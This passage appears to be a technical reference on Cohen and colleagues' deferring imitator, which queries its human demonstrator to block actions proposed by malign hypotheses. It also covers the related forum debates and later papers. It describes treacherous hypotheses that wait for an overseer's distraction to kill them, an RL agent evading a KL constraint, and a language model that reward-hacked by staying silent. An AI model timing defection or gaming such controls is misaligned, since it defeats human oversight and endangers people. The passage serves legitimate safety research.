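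The imitator updates its weights only after queries. It draws its own actions from its hypotheses, so they carry no information about the driver, and counting them as evidence would let the imitator confirm its own guesses. They do remain part of the history, and a hypothesis can use them to predict what the driver will do next. Since the imitator decides whether to query before it sees the driver's choice, the actions it observes are a fair sample of what the driver does in the situations where it queries.

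### The top set

The imitator can't demand agreement from every hypothesis that the data allow. In a broad class there will almost always be some hypothesis that gives a perfectly ordinary action next to no probability, and the imitator would query forever. Instead it consults a top set, whose size depends on a caution parameter α between 0 and 1. The imitator ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, and the n-th one belongs to the top set if

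wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

A hypothesis's weight must be at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The table shows an example with five hypotheses.

| Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | In the top set at α = 0.1? | At α = 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Yes | Yes |
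| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | No | No |

The n-th heaviest hypothesis makes up at most 1/n of the running total, so the top set never has more than 1/α members, even when the class is infinite. It always includes every hypothesis whose posterior weight is at least α. At α = 1 it contains only the heaviest hypothesis, which the imitator follows without ever querying. Lowering α makes the imitator resemble the demonstrator more reliably but query for longer. Cohen and colleagues say that choosing α well requires an estimate of the true hypothesis's prior weight, but they have no general advice on how to get one.

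### The minimum and the leftover

The imitator performs each action unassisted with the smallest probability that any member of the top set assigns to it. Cohen and colleagues adapted this minimum from a pessimistic reinforcement-learning agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to pick the action. An action's total probability is therefore its unassisted probability plus θ times the probability that the demonstrator picks it.

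The table gives the results for the driver, first with the three ordinary hypotheses and then with a malign one that assigns probability 1 to the side street.

| | Main road | Side street | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Hypothesis B | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Hypothesis C | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| **Imitator with A, B and C in the top set** | **0.6** | **0.1** | **0.3** |
| Malign hypothesis | 0 | 1 | |
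| **Imitator with all four in the top set** | **0** | **0.1** | **0.9** |

Without the malign hypothesis, the imitator can draw one random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.6 it takes the main road, between 0.6 and 0.7 it takes the side street, and above 0.7 it queries. In a comment under the post, Cohen corrected a reader's summary, explaining that the imitator samples only the action, not a hypothesis, and that every hypothesis in the top set contributes to the probabilities.

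The query probability of 0.3 is the gap between hypothesis A's 0.9 and hypothesis C's 0.6. Hypothesis B lies between them, so it has no effect. If every hypothesis were deterministic, each would give one action probability 1 and the rest 0. The minimum would then be 1 for an action the whole top set agreed on, and 0 for every action if any of them disagreed. This is the consensus rule, with the top set serving as the plausible hypotheses.

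### What a malign hypothesis can still do

The malign hypothesis in the table gives the side street probability 1, but the side street's unassisted probability stays at 0.1 because a minimum can't be larger than any of the numbers it is taken over. So as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, no action's unassisted probability is higher than the probability the true hypothesis gives it. An action the demonstrator would never take then has no chance of happening, either unassisted or through a query.

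A malign hypothesis can still gain some indirect influence by lowering probabilities. Suppose hypothesis B is true, so the driver takes the side street 20% of the time. Without the malign hypothesis, the side street's total probability is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16. With it, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The malign hypothesis rules out the main road as an unassisted action, which makes the side street more likely than the 20% it would have with the driver always at the wheel. Cohen described this as the best option left to a malign hypothesis while an honest one is in the top set. It can make one action the demonstrator might take more likely by suppressing another.

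This influence is limited. An action's unassisted probability is at most the demonstrator's, and querying adds θ times the demonstrator's probability. The total is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability, which is never more than double in a single round. These factors can multiply over many rounds, and the paper's theorems bound the result.

Each query may also eliminate the malign hypothesis. There is an 80% chance that the driver takes the main road, which would rule the hypothesis out permanently because it gave that road probability zero. If the driver takes the side street, the hypothesis's weight relative to the true hypothesis rises fivefold. But if it keeps making the same prediction, it has only a 0.16% chance of remaining after four queries.

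A more careful malign hypothesis would make the kind of small shift Christiano had in mind, and might put the side street at 0.3 when the truth is 0.2. If only this hypothesis and the true one are in the top set, the imitator takes the main road with probability 0.7, takes the side street with probability 0.2 and queries with probability 0.1. On average, the imitator would need to observe about 180 trips to make the malign hypothesis a hundred times less credible, which takes about 1,800 rounds at one query every ten rounds. Over that time the side street's total probability is 0.22 instead of 0.20. A shift this small is hard to detect, but it also has very little effect per round.

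All of this depends on the true hypothesis staying in the top set. Suppose the malign hypothesis that gives the side street probability 1 has posterior weight 0.95 and the true one has 0.05. At α = 0.1, the top set contains only the malign hypothesis, so the imitator always takes the side street and never queries. At α = 0.01, the top set also includes the true hypothesis, and the imitator queries with probability 0.8.

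The size of an action also affects how often the imitator queries. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) calls the same sum of minimum probabilities the "overlap". Its method combines several generative models and abstains where Cohen's imitator would query. The overlap can be large for a yes-or-no decision, but for language models it may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. If two hypotheses give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, they share 70% of their probability on that decision. Over 100 such independent decisions, they share at most about 0.12%. An imitator that treated all 100 decisions as a single action would query almost every time, while one that treated them separately would query on about 30 of them.

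### The travel agency

The 2022 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of the paper includes a small simulation of a travel agency with three clients, who can quit. In each time step, client 1 turns up with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each, so only 3/8 of the steps call for a real decision. Each decision consists of four yes-or-no features. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A hypothesis is a list of 12 such probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses.

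Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client quit in any run. About 12,300 steps in each run involved a client, so the imitator queried on roughly 4% of its decisions.

The paper also shows the state of one run after 1,000 steps. The demonstrator's true probabilities of "yes" for client 2 were 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1, so the sequence no, yes, no, yes had a true probability of 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1, or about 0.22. Hypotheses in the top set gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used 0.11. The hypothesis that gave this minimum had 2/3 instead of 1/3 for the third feature. Its posterior weight was about one in four million, still far above 10⁻¹⁴. Repeating the calculation for the other possible answers gives a query probability of about 0.63 if client 2 had come next. The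 posterior weights imply that the imitator had already watched the demonstrator handle this client 44 times.

A rough calculation accounts for the total of about 487 queries. Suppose a rival hypothesis assigns probability 2/3 to a feature whose true probability is 1/3. Each "no" from the demonstrator halves the rival's weight relative to the truth, and each "yes" doubles it. "No" comes up twice as often, so on average the weight halves once for every three demonstrations. The rival leaves the top set after about 46 halvings, since 2⁻⁴⁶ is close to 10⁻¹⁴, which takes about 140 demonstrations. Three clients therefore need about 420, and somewhat more because each client has several features and queries continue until the rivals for every feature have left the top set. By the same reasoning, α = 10⁻⁷ would have led to about half as many queries.

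Once the true hypothesis is the only one left in the top set, the minimum probabilities add up to one and the imitator never queries again. If a wrong hypothesis were the only one left, the imitator would also stop querying, and it could never correct the error because its weights change only after queries.

With an infinite class, the queries may become rarer without ever stopping. In the discussion under the post, Cohen warned against assuming that results for deterministic hypotheses carry over easily, because probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum. For example, an imitator that queried with probability 1/t in round t would make about 14 queries on average in its first million rounds, and the expected number would keep growing without limit.

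Every hypothesis in the travel agency example was benign, with fixed probabilities, so a wrong hypothesis tended to lose weight whenever the demonstrator handled the client it was wrong about. Each demonstration could count against thousands of hypotheses, which is why a few hundred queries were enough for half a million hypotheses. A malign hypothesis that matched the true probabilities until a chosen moment, then changed its behaviour, would lose no weight relative to the true hypothesis in any demonstration before then.

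## What is proved about the deferring imitator

The main theorems of Cohen and colleagues bound how often the imitator queries the demonstrator, how likely it is to drop the true hypothesis from its top set, and how far events can depart from what would have happened if the demonstrator had chosen every action. The theorems assume nothing about the wrong hypotheses, so they hold even if some are malign and the imitator can't identify them in advance.

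In the formulas, w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the demonstrator, |A| is the number of available actions, α is the caution parameter, and θ is the probability that the imitator queries in a given round. One combination of these appears in four of the five bounds:

S = |A| · (1/α³) · (24/w + 12).

| Theorem | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited querying | Over an infinite run, the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite expected sum | E[Σ θ³] ≤ S |
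| 2. Truth in the top set | The true hypothesis probably stays in the top set for the whole run | Probability ≥ 1 − α/w |
| 3. Convergence | If it does, the imitator's unassisted probabilities approach the demonstrator's | E[Σ gap³] ≤ S/(1 − α/w) |
| 4. KL bound | The divergence between the imitator's and the demonstrator's course of events grows more slowly than time | KL after t rounds ≤ S^(1/3) · t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w) |
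| 5. Unlikely events | Events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator | x ≤ p · exp(t^(2/3) · (S/x)^(1/3)) |

In the last row, p is the event's probability when the demonstrator always acts. x is the same event's probability under the imitator, counting only runs in which the true hypothesis stays in the top set.

### Keeping the true hypothesis

Theorem 2 relies on the fact that one divided by the true hypothesis's posterior weight never rises on average. Take the three ordinary hypotheses about the driver, each with weight 1/3, and suppose hypothesis B is true, so the driver takes the side street 20% of the time. The inverse weight of B starts at 3. If the driver takes the side street, B's weight falls to 2/7 and the inverse rises to 3.5. If the driver takes the main road, B's weight rises to 8/23 and the inverse falls to 2.875. The average is 0.2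 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 2.875 = 3. The same cancellation happens for any set of hypotheses, because Bayes' rule divides the inverse weight by the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the action, and averaging multiplies by that probability.

A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever growing k-fold. The true hypothesis can leave the top set only if the inverse weight grows from its initial value of 1/w to 1/α, a factor of w/α, so the chance that it ever leaves is at most α/w.

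Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the inverse posterior weight to the price of a stock that nobody can profit from on average. Such a price has at most a 1/k chance of growing k-fold, because otherwise an investor could buy the stock at the start, sell it once it had grown that much, and make an expected profit. The paper describes the corresponding limit on the posterior weight as tight.

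The bound covers the whole infinite run, so it holds no matter how late a malign hypothesis departs from the true one. It doesn't depend on the number of malign hypotheses, except that more weight on them leaves less for the true hypothesis.

### Why the queries thin out

The imitator queries when its top hypotheses disagree, so the proof of Theorem 1 has to bound the errors those hypotheses can make over a lifetime. The proof starts with the easier case of a learner that sees the demonstrator's action in every round.

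If this learner averages the predictions of its n heaviest hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weights, the squared errors of the average add up to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove this for any n and any length of run. They multiply each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, and add up the n largest products. The total is at least w times the true probability of the data, because the true hypothesis's product is either one of the n largest or no larger than any of them. The total is also at most the sum over all hypotheses, which is the ordinary Bayesian mixture. Together these two limits keep the total expected error finite. The full mixture has a better error bound, which grows with ln(1/w) instead of 1/w, because the bound for the n-hypothesis average must also account for changes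 in which n are heaviest.

The accuracy of the averages then carries over to each hypothesis in the top set. The n-th hypothesis's prediction can be computed from two averages, one that includes it and one that stops just before it. Suppose it holds 1% of the combined weight and both averages are within 0.001 of the truth. Its prediction can then be off by at most about 0.2, because dividing by the small share magnifies each error about a hundredfold. In general, a share of at least α magnifies squared errors by at most a factor on the order of 1/α². Summing over the top set, which has at most 1/α members, raises the factor to 1/α³.

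The query probability θ is the sum, over all actions, of the gap between the demonstrator's probability for that action and the smallest probability any hypothesis in the top set gives it. The square of this sum is at most |A| times the sum of the squared gaps, so for a learner that sees the demonstrator's action every round, the expected sum of θ² is at most S. The imitator sees that action only when it queries, which happens with probability θ, so the proof weights each round's θ² by θ and bounds the expected sum of θ³ instead.

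A finite sum of cubes still permits an infinite number of queries, but it forces the fraction of rounds with a query towards zero.

When the hypotheses are deterministic, the query probability is always 0 or 1, so the sum of its cubes is the number of queries. For 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and two actions, the enumeration learner needs at most 999 queries. For an imitator that behaves in the same way, Theorem 1 with α = 1/1,000 gives a limit of about 5 × 10¹³ queries.

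### From one round to a whole run

While the true hypothesis is in the top set, no unassisted probability exceeds the demonstrator's, so the gaps between the two all have the same sign and add up to θ. Theorem 3 follows from Theorem 1, and dividing by 1 − α/w accounts for considering only runs in which the true hypothesis stays in the top set.

Including the actions the demonstrator takes when queried, each action is at most (1 + θ) times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over a run, so any particular history is at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θₜ) times as likely under the imitator.

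Theorem 4 expresses this as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the histories that the imitator produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a history's probability under the imitator and its probability under the demonstrator. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if the imitator might do something that the demonstrator never would. Since ln(1 + θ) is at most θ, the divergence after t rounds is at most the expected sum of the query probabilities.

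The average of t non-negative numbers is never larger than the cube root of their average cube, and Theorem 1 limits the average cube to S/t. So

expected θ₁ + … + θₜ ≤ t · (S/t)^(1/3) = S^(1/3) · t^(2/3).

This is the main term of Theorem 4, and the same line bounds the expected number of queries. The term divided by t goes to zero, so the divergence per round does too. The total divergence may keep growing, and Cohen confirmed in the comments under his post that the bound on it won't approach zero however much data the imitator has.

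Replacing the divergence with θ makes the bound much looser. In the driver example with the malign hypothesis, the imitator queried with probability 0.9 and took the side street with total probability 0.28 instead of 0.2. The divergence in that round is about 0.018, but the proof replaces it with 0.9.

Theorem 5 concerns bad events, such as the car running out of fuel. The product of the (1 + θ) factors would limit such an event directly if the imitator always made a typical number of queries. But the event might happen only in unusual runs with far more queries, and Theorem 1 limits only the average over all runs. If the event has probability x under the imitator, the expected sum of cubes within those runs could be as large as S/x. Solving the inequality in the table for x gives the form that Cohen and colleagues state:

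x ≤ t²S / [ln(t²S/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²S/27p)^(1/3))]³.

As p shrinks, this limit falls only in inverse proportion to the cube of ln(1/p), so making an event a million times less likely under the demonstrator may lower the limit only slightly. The limit is also above 1, and therefore trivial, until p is smaller than exp(−S^(1/3) · t^(2/3)).

Much stronger bounds hold for simpler events. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, x is exactly zero, so the imitator's overall chance of causing it is at most α/w. If the demonstrator's probability of taking some dangerous action is at most p in every situation, then summing over rounds shows that the imitator's chance of taking that action within t rounds is at most p × (t + expected number of queries) + α/w. The weak general bound matters for events that build up through individually ordinary actions, like the trips that leave the driver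 without petrol.

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano asked whether the probability of a catastrophe could be limited to (1 + ε) times the demonstrator's probability, for a small ε. Cohen thought the method could achieve this but had not proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

### The size of the bounds

The travel-agency simulation has 17 actions, a prior weight of 1/531,441 on the true hypothesis, and α = 10⁻¹⁴, which makes S about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Theorem 1's bound on the expected number of queries, S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), is smaller than t only when t is larger than S, so it limits the number of queries only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The simulated imitator made about 490 queries in 32,768 steps. For that many steps, Theorem 4 bounds the divergence at about 6 × 10¹⁹, while the observed number of queries implies that it was at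 most a few hundred.

Theorem 2 gives useful bounds from the first step. With the same numbers, the chance of ever losing the true hypothesis is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the demonstrator takes some action with probability at most 10⁻⁹ in every situation, the chance that she takes it within 32,768 steps is at most about 3.28 × 10⁻⁵. For the imitator, the 490 queries raise this bound to about 3.33 × 10⁻⁵.

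S is so large partly because Theorem 2 is informative only if α is well below w. For example, setting α = w/100 for a 1% risk of losing the truth makes the factor 1/α³ equal to 10⁶/w³. Together with the factor 24/w, this makes S grow with the fourth power of 1/w. Under a prior that halves the weight for each additional bit of description, one more bit multiplies S by 16, and ten more bits multiply it by about 10¹².

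Cohen and colleagues call this quartic dependence a weakness. The only proof they found of the cubic dependence on 1/α is "fairly circuitous", and they don't know whether a better rate is possible. By comparison, the enumeration learner's worst case grows only linearly with 1/w.

They also suggest letting the demonstrator act for the first N rounds, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior, as a partial remedy. The true hypothesis's share of the weight doubles each round if hypotheses holding half the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action. But if the hypotheses err one at a time, as malign ones might, its share grows only slightly each round.

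### If the demonstrator is not in the class

All five theorems assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption often can't be met, because a computational model of a person will never be exact. They expect that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too, but they have not proved this.

Suppose the driver takes the side street 20% of the time, but the best honest hypothesis puts it at 25%. A malign hypothesis puts it at exactly 20% until it errs. If the two start with equal weight, the observed trips gradually favor the malign one, and after about 1,300 trips the honest one's share of the weight is down to one in 10,000. The two differ by 0.05, so the imitator queries about one round in 20 and needs about 26,000 rounds to observe that many trips. At α = 10⁻⁴, the honest hypothesis then drops out of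 the top set, and the malign one can err without causing a query. The malign hypothesis would not have had this advantage if the class had contained an exact one.

### Choosing α

Theorem 2 also requires a good guess at w. If the programmers think that w is 2⁻²⁰ and choose α = 2⁻²⁷, they expect a risk below 1%. But if w is really 2⁻⁴⁰, then α/w is 8,192 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Koen Holtman, a safety researcher, discussed such a case with Cohen under the post. In Holtman's thought experiment, every wrong hypothesis is a planner with its own goal, and the human demonstrator has a hammer ready to smash the agent if it misbehaves. The planners foresee this, so they all predict exactly what the demonstrator would do. They also foresee when the demonstrator will be distracted, and for that moment they all predict the same action, killing the demonstrator. Cohen agreed that the imitator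 will query instead of acting if the true hypothesis is still in the top set then. Cohen added that queries become rare but still come at the right time, because they depend on what the treacherous hypotheses do.

Holtman then gave a numerical example with 10¹⁰ hypotheses of equal prior weight. They have all predicted the same actions, so their posterior weights are also equal. The n-th hypothesis in the ranking holds 1/n of the running total, so at α = 10⁻⁴ the top set contains exactly 10⁴ hypotheses. Ties are broken arbitrarily, so the true hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, and the imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set contains all the hypotheses, and the true one blocks the action. The wrong hypotheses all err at once, so a single query then eliminates them all. Holtman accepted that the method solves the problem in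 that case.

Holtman argued that for larger values of α, the prior would have to favour benign hypotheses over treacherous ones, and nobody had shown how to arrange that. Cohen replied that wrong hypotheses lose their place in the posterior once they err. Holtman answered that this may come too late. After the killing, queries to the dead demonstrator return no action, so the imitator eventually learns to do nothing, which formally counts as imitating its demonstrator very well. The theorems guarantee nothing in this example, where α/w is a million, because Theorem 2 is then empty and Theorem 3 requires α < w.

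Setting α very low also has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues tested a safety filter that uses the same top set, in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards. The game exploded if a reward was too high. The filter blocked an action if any hypothesis in the top set assigned too high a probability to that action causing an explosion. With α near 0, the filter rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the game exploded often. For intermediate values, it performed similarly to a filter that used the average over all hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

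In the same experiments, the filter's risk estimate for large α was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an action's true explosion probability was 0.5, the filter usually underestimated the risk at large α. The good overall results came from less dangerous actions, so a developer who tunes α by average accuracy could be misled about the more dangerous ones, which matter most.

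### Fair environments

Theorems 4 and 5 compare two whole courses of events, so Cohen and colleagues need to assume that the environment and the demonstrator are fair. An environment is fair if its response to an action doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A demonstrator is fair if their choices don't depend on who chose the earlier actions.

Without fairness, even perfect imitation wouldn't guarantee that events unfold in the same way. If a client cancels an order on learning that a machine wrote the email, the machine can't avoid this by writing exactly what the sales representative would have written. Demonstrators may also change their habits because of the imitator, for instance by paying less attention once it handles most decisions. Theorems 1 to 3 don't need fairness, because they concern only the probabilities of actions given what has happened so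 far.

One commenter under the post noted that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. Another pointed out that a malign hypothesis might act through the physical side effects of the computation instead of its output. The theorems don't cover such an attack, because they assume the imitator affects the world only through its actions and queries.

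### Later results

The 2024 papers that build on the imitator reuse Theorem 2 and do not improve the cubic bound. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to reinforcement-learning agents. Developers often restrain such an agent by limiting its KL divergence from a trusted "base policy", which in practice is a model that imitates people. The paper proves that this may restrain the agent very little if the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator gives some probability to any simple behaviour in a situation it has never seen, because it can't rule the behaviour out. An agent can therefore wait for a new situation and then pursue its reward almost without limit. The KL divergence this adds doesn't depend on how much training data the imitator had.

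The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real language model by training one to play a teacher and elicit positive replies from a simulated student. The KL budget was 10 or 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing in many of its turns, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing.

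The deferring imitator avoids this problem in theory, because of the same ceiling on its unassisted probabilities. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, an agent that diverges from the imitator by at most b also diverges from the demonstrator by at most b, so it can never take an action the demonstrator would never take. But when the hypotheses disagree, there may be no policy within this limit, so the agent also has to be able to stop and ask.

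Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that has no Bayesian prior. Each round has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to what its mentor would achieve. They first show that in general, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

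Plaut and colleagues' positive result needs two assumptions. First, the learner must know a class that contains the mentor's policy and is learnable in the usual sense, for example because an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner. Second, the mentor's choice in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. The learner's extra risk of catastrophe and its query rate then both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The mentor's policy is deterministic, and the comparison uses the situations that the learner actually met, whereas Theorems 4 and 5 compare the imitator with the course of events that the demonstrator would have produced. Plaut and colleagues drop the prior but still assume a form of realizability.

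Work on imitation in tasks that restart has proved more under weaker assumptions. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) does not assume that the expert belongs to the learner's class, and *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the total number of queries to the expert. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that in general, choosing when to query the expert improves on training from recordings of the expert by at most a logarithmic factor. That result is about the number of episodes needed for good performance, and a learner in a restarting task can make a fatal mistake in one episode and continue in the next.

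## How many queries malign hypotheses can force

The theorems about the deferring imitator give an upper bound on its queries, but the bound is far too loose to show how many queries malign hypotheses could force. In the discussion under Cohen's post, Paul Christiano worked toward a lower bound by describing a case in which a safe learner needs about as many queries as it has hypotheses.

The case has N equally weighted hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator. One is true, the other N − 1 are malign, and the learner faces N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. In one round, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the malign hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. In each of the other rounds, a different malign hypothesis predicts the wrong action and the rest predict correctly. The table shows four hypotheses, with the shared error in round 3.

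| Hypothesis | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Malign A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Malign B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malign C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every round, one hypothesis disagrees with the other three. A learner that always followed the majority would be right in rounds 1, 2 and 4 but would cause the catastrophe in round 3, where the true hypothesis is in the minority. The class in which each hypothesis outputs "yes" on one input forces queries in the same way, but it has no round in which several hypotheses make the same error.

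Cohen noted that the rounds differ slightly because each query eliminates a hypothesis. By round 3 only malign C still opposes the true hypothesis, so that round's query is the last. If the shared error is equally likely to come in any round, the learner makes about N/2 queries on average, which still grows in proportion to N.

With equal weights, the true hypothesis has prior weight w = 1/N, so the number of queries grows like 1/w. Theorists usually hope for growth like the logarithm of 1/w. For w = 2^−30, logarithmic growth would mean 30 queries instead of about a billion. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a person has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14), which corresponds to a description of more than a hundred trillion bits. Cohen conceded that no method could beat 1/w in this case, and that the bound Cohen and colleagues had proved was worse than 1/w.

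### What early data can do

Cohen replied that real data look nothing like this case at the start. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, an enormous number of heavier hypotheses, rather than just one, will have predicted a different paragraph. Cohen would expect at least half of the heavier hypotheses to fail immediately. As long as each observation eliminates at least half of those that remain, the number of observations the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

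This stage may end once every surviving rival can predict correctly and errs only on purpose, each at a different time. Cohen argued that by then the true hypothesis's share of the weight is no longer as tiny as it was at the start. The survivors all contain a good description of the person, so the true hypothesis competes only with malign ones, and its share is roughly one divided by the malign-to-true ratio. If the malign hypotheses together started with a million times the weight of the true one, the learner might need about a million more queries. A number of queries proportional to that ratio, plus a logarithmic number for the early stage, did not seem very bad to Cohen.

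Christiano thought this moved the difficulty without removing it. The logarithm of 2^(10^14) is still 10^14, so the learner would have to start from a large body of relevant data, as both of them assumed. The theorem also doesn't cover the early stage, and Christiano wanted someone to formalize that step if the argument depended on it. Cohen agreed, but suspected the only way to formalize it would be to translate the English claim into mathematics and call it "Assumption 2".

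### Kosoy's threshold rule

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Christiano with an algorithm whose query count has the same two parts. The sketch assumes two possible answers, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. It also needs two numbers, for which Kosoy used letters that mean something else in KWIK learning:

- δ is a known lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The learner discards every hypothesis lighter than δ before it starts.
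- ε is a known upper bound on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses.

In each round, the learner adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that no observation has contradicted. Let p₀ be the total for those that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1.

1. If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, the learner answers 0.
2. If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it answers 1.
3. Otherwise it queries.

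The malign hypotheses can't shift the balance by more than ε, so, as Cohen pointed out in a reply, a side that leads by more than ε would still lead without them. The learner therefore either gives the answer the benign hypotheses would have chosen by weighted majority or asks. Setting ε to 1 makes the margin impossible to reach, which leaves only the consensus rule.

Let T be the combined weight of the surviving hypotheses. The learner queries only if the weights of the two sides differ by at most ε, so the larger side weighs at most (T + ε)/2. The true answer eliminates one side, so each query at least halves T − ε, and T falls to 2ε after about log₂(1/ε) queries. After that, each query may eliminate only one hypothesis, but every survivor weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ remain. Kosoy gives the total as roughly O(log 1/ε + ε/δ).

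Take ε = 2^−10 and δ = 2^−30. After 10 queries, T is below 2^−9. After 30, it is below ε + δ, so at most 2^20 (1,048,576) hypotheses can remain. Eliminating all but the true one takes at most 1,048,575 more queries, for a total of at most 1,048,605. The same reasoning gives a general bound of log₂(1/δ) + ε/δ − 1, which the table compares with the consensus rule's 1/δ − 1.

| Malign weight ε | True weight δ | Ratio ε/δ | Consensus rule | Threshold rule |
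|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−25 | 2^−30 | 32 | About 1.07 billion | 61 |
| 2^−10 | 2^−20 | 1,024 | About 1.05 million | 1,043 |
| 2^−10 | 2^−30 | About 1.05 million | About 1.07 billion | About 1.05 million |
| 2^−10 | 2^−110 | 2^100 | About 1.3 × 10^33 | About 1.3 × 10^30 |

The first and third rows have the same true weight, but the threshold rule's bound differs between them by a factor of about 17,000 because it depends mainly on the malign-to-true ratio. The huge number of harmless wrong hypotheses adds only the logarithmic term, because the learner may outvote them.

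Christiano accepted that this settled the query count for deterministic people. When people act partly at random, a malign hypothesis can work through small shifts in probability. For that case Christiano expected something like ε²/δ² queries, or about a trillion in the example above, but gave no derivation. Christiano also suggested that keeping the chance of catastrophe within (1 + x) times the demonstrator's own chance requires at least on the order of 1/x queries, and Cohen doubted that anyone could do better.

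### Overruling the true hypothesis

The threshold rule saves queries by sometimes answering against a plausible hypothesis that may be the true one, which the consensus rule never does. Suppose ε = 0.1, the true hypothesis and those that agree with it hold 0.3 of the weight, and harmless but mistaken hypotheses hold 0.7. The threshold rule gives the mistaken majority's answer, where a consensus learner would have queried. If the threshold learner sees true answers only when it queries, it gets no correction and repeats the mistake whenever the same situation comes up.

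Kosoy handles this by assuming that any predictor using a subset of the prior without malign hypotheses is safe. The learner may be wrong, but only in ways that a predictor without malign hypotheses might also be wrong. Kosoy finds this assumption plausible on its face but wants a formal justification for it. Kosoy also assumes that a query never makes a safe course of action unsafe, but says that people should question this.

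In an earlier comment, Kosoy had called a similar shortcut cheating, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis. The driver who runs out of petrol by taking the main road every day is an example. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that every dangerous strategy is complicated relative to the demonstrator, meaning that no short program could turn a description of the demonstrator into a dangerous plan. Nobody in the discussion worked out whether the threshold rule is safe under that assumption.

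The rule also depends on guessing ε correctly. In this reference's first worked example, the malign hypothesis has weight 0.6 and the other two have 0.4 between them. With ε = 0.6 the learner queries. With ε = 0.1 it outputs the malign answer, because 0.6 is more than 0.4 + 0.1. Kosoy admitted that choosing δ and ε isn't easy, but thought that any method for aligning AI would have parameters of this kind.

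### Competing with a better prior

Under Kosoy's safety assumption, the learner only has to match a predictor with a better prior, rather than the truth in every round. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already recast KWIK learning along these lines. The learner has a prior Q over rules that label each input 0 or 1, but the true rule comes from some other prior, P, which the learner doesn't know. The learner aims to do almost as well, averaged over P, as one that knew P from the start.

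This is hopeless if P and Q have nothing to do with each other, so the talk adds a "grain of truth" condition for every rule f:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

If k = 1,000, Q must give at least 0.01% probability to a rule that P gives 10%. Summing the inequality over rules shows that any event is at most k times as likely under P as under Q. So if the learner's own beliefs, Q, give a catastrophe a probability of less than one in a million, its probability under P is less than one in a thousand.

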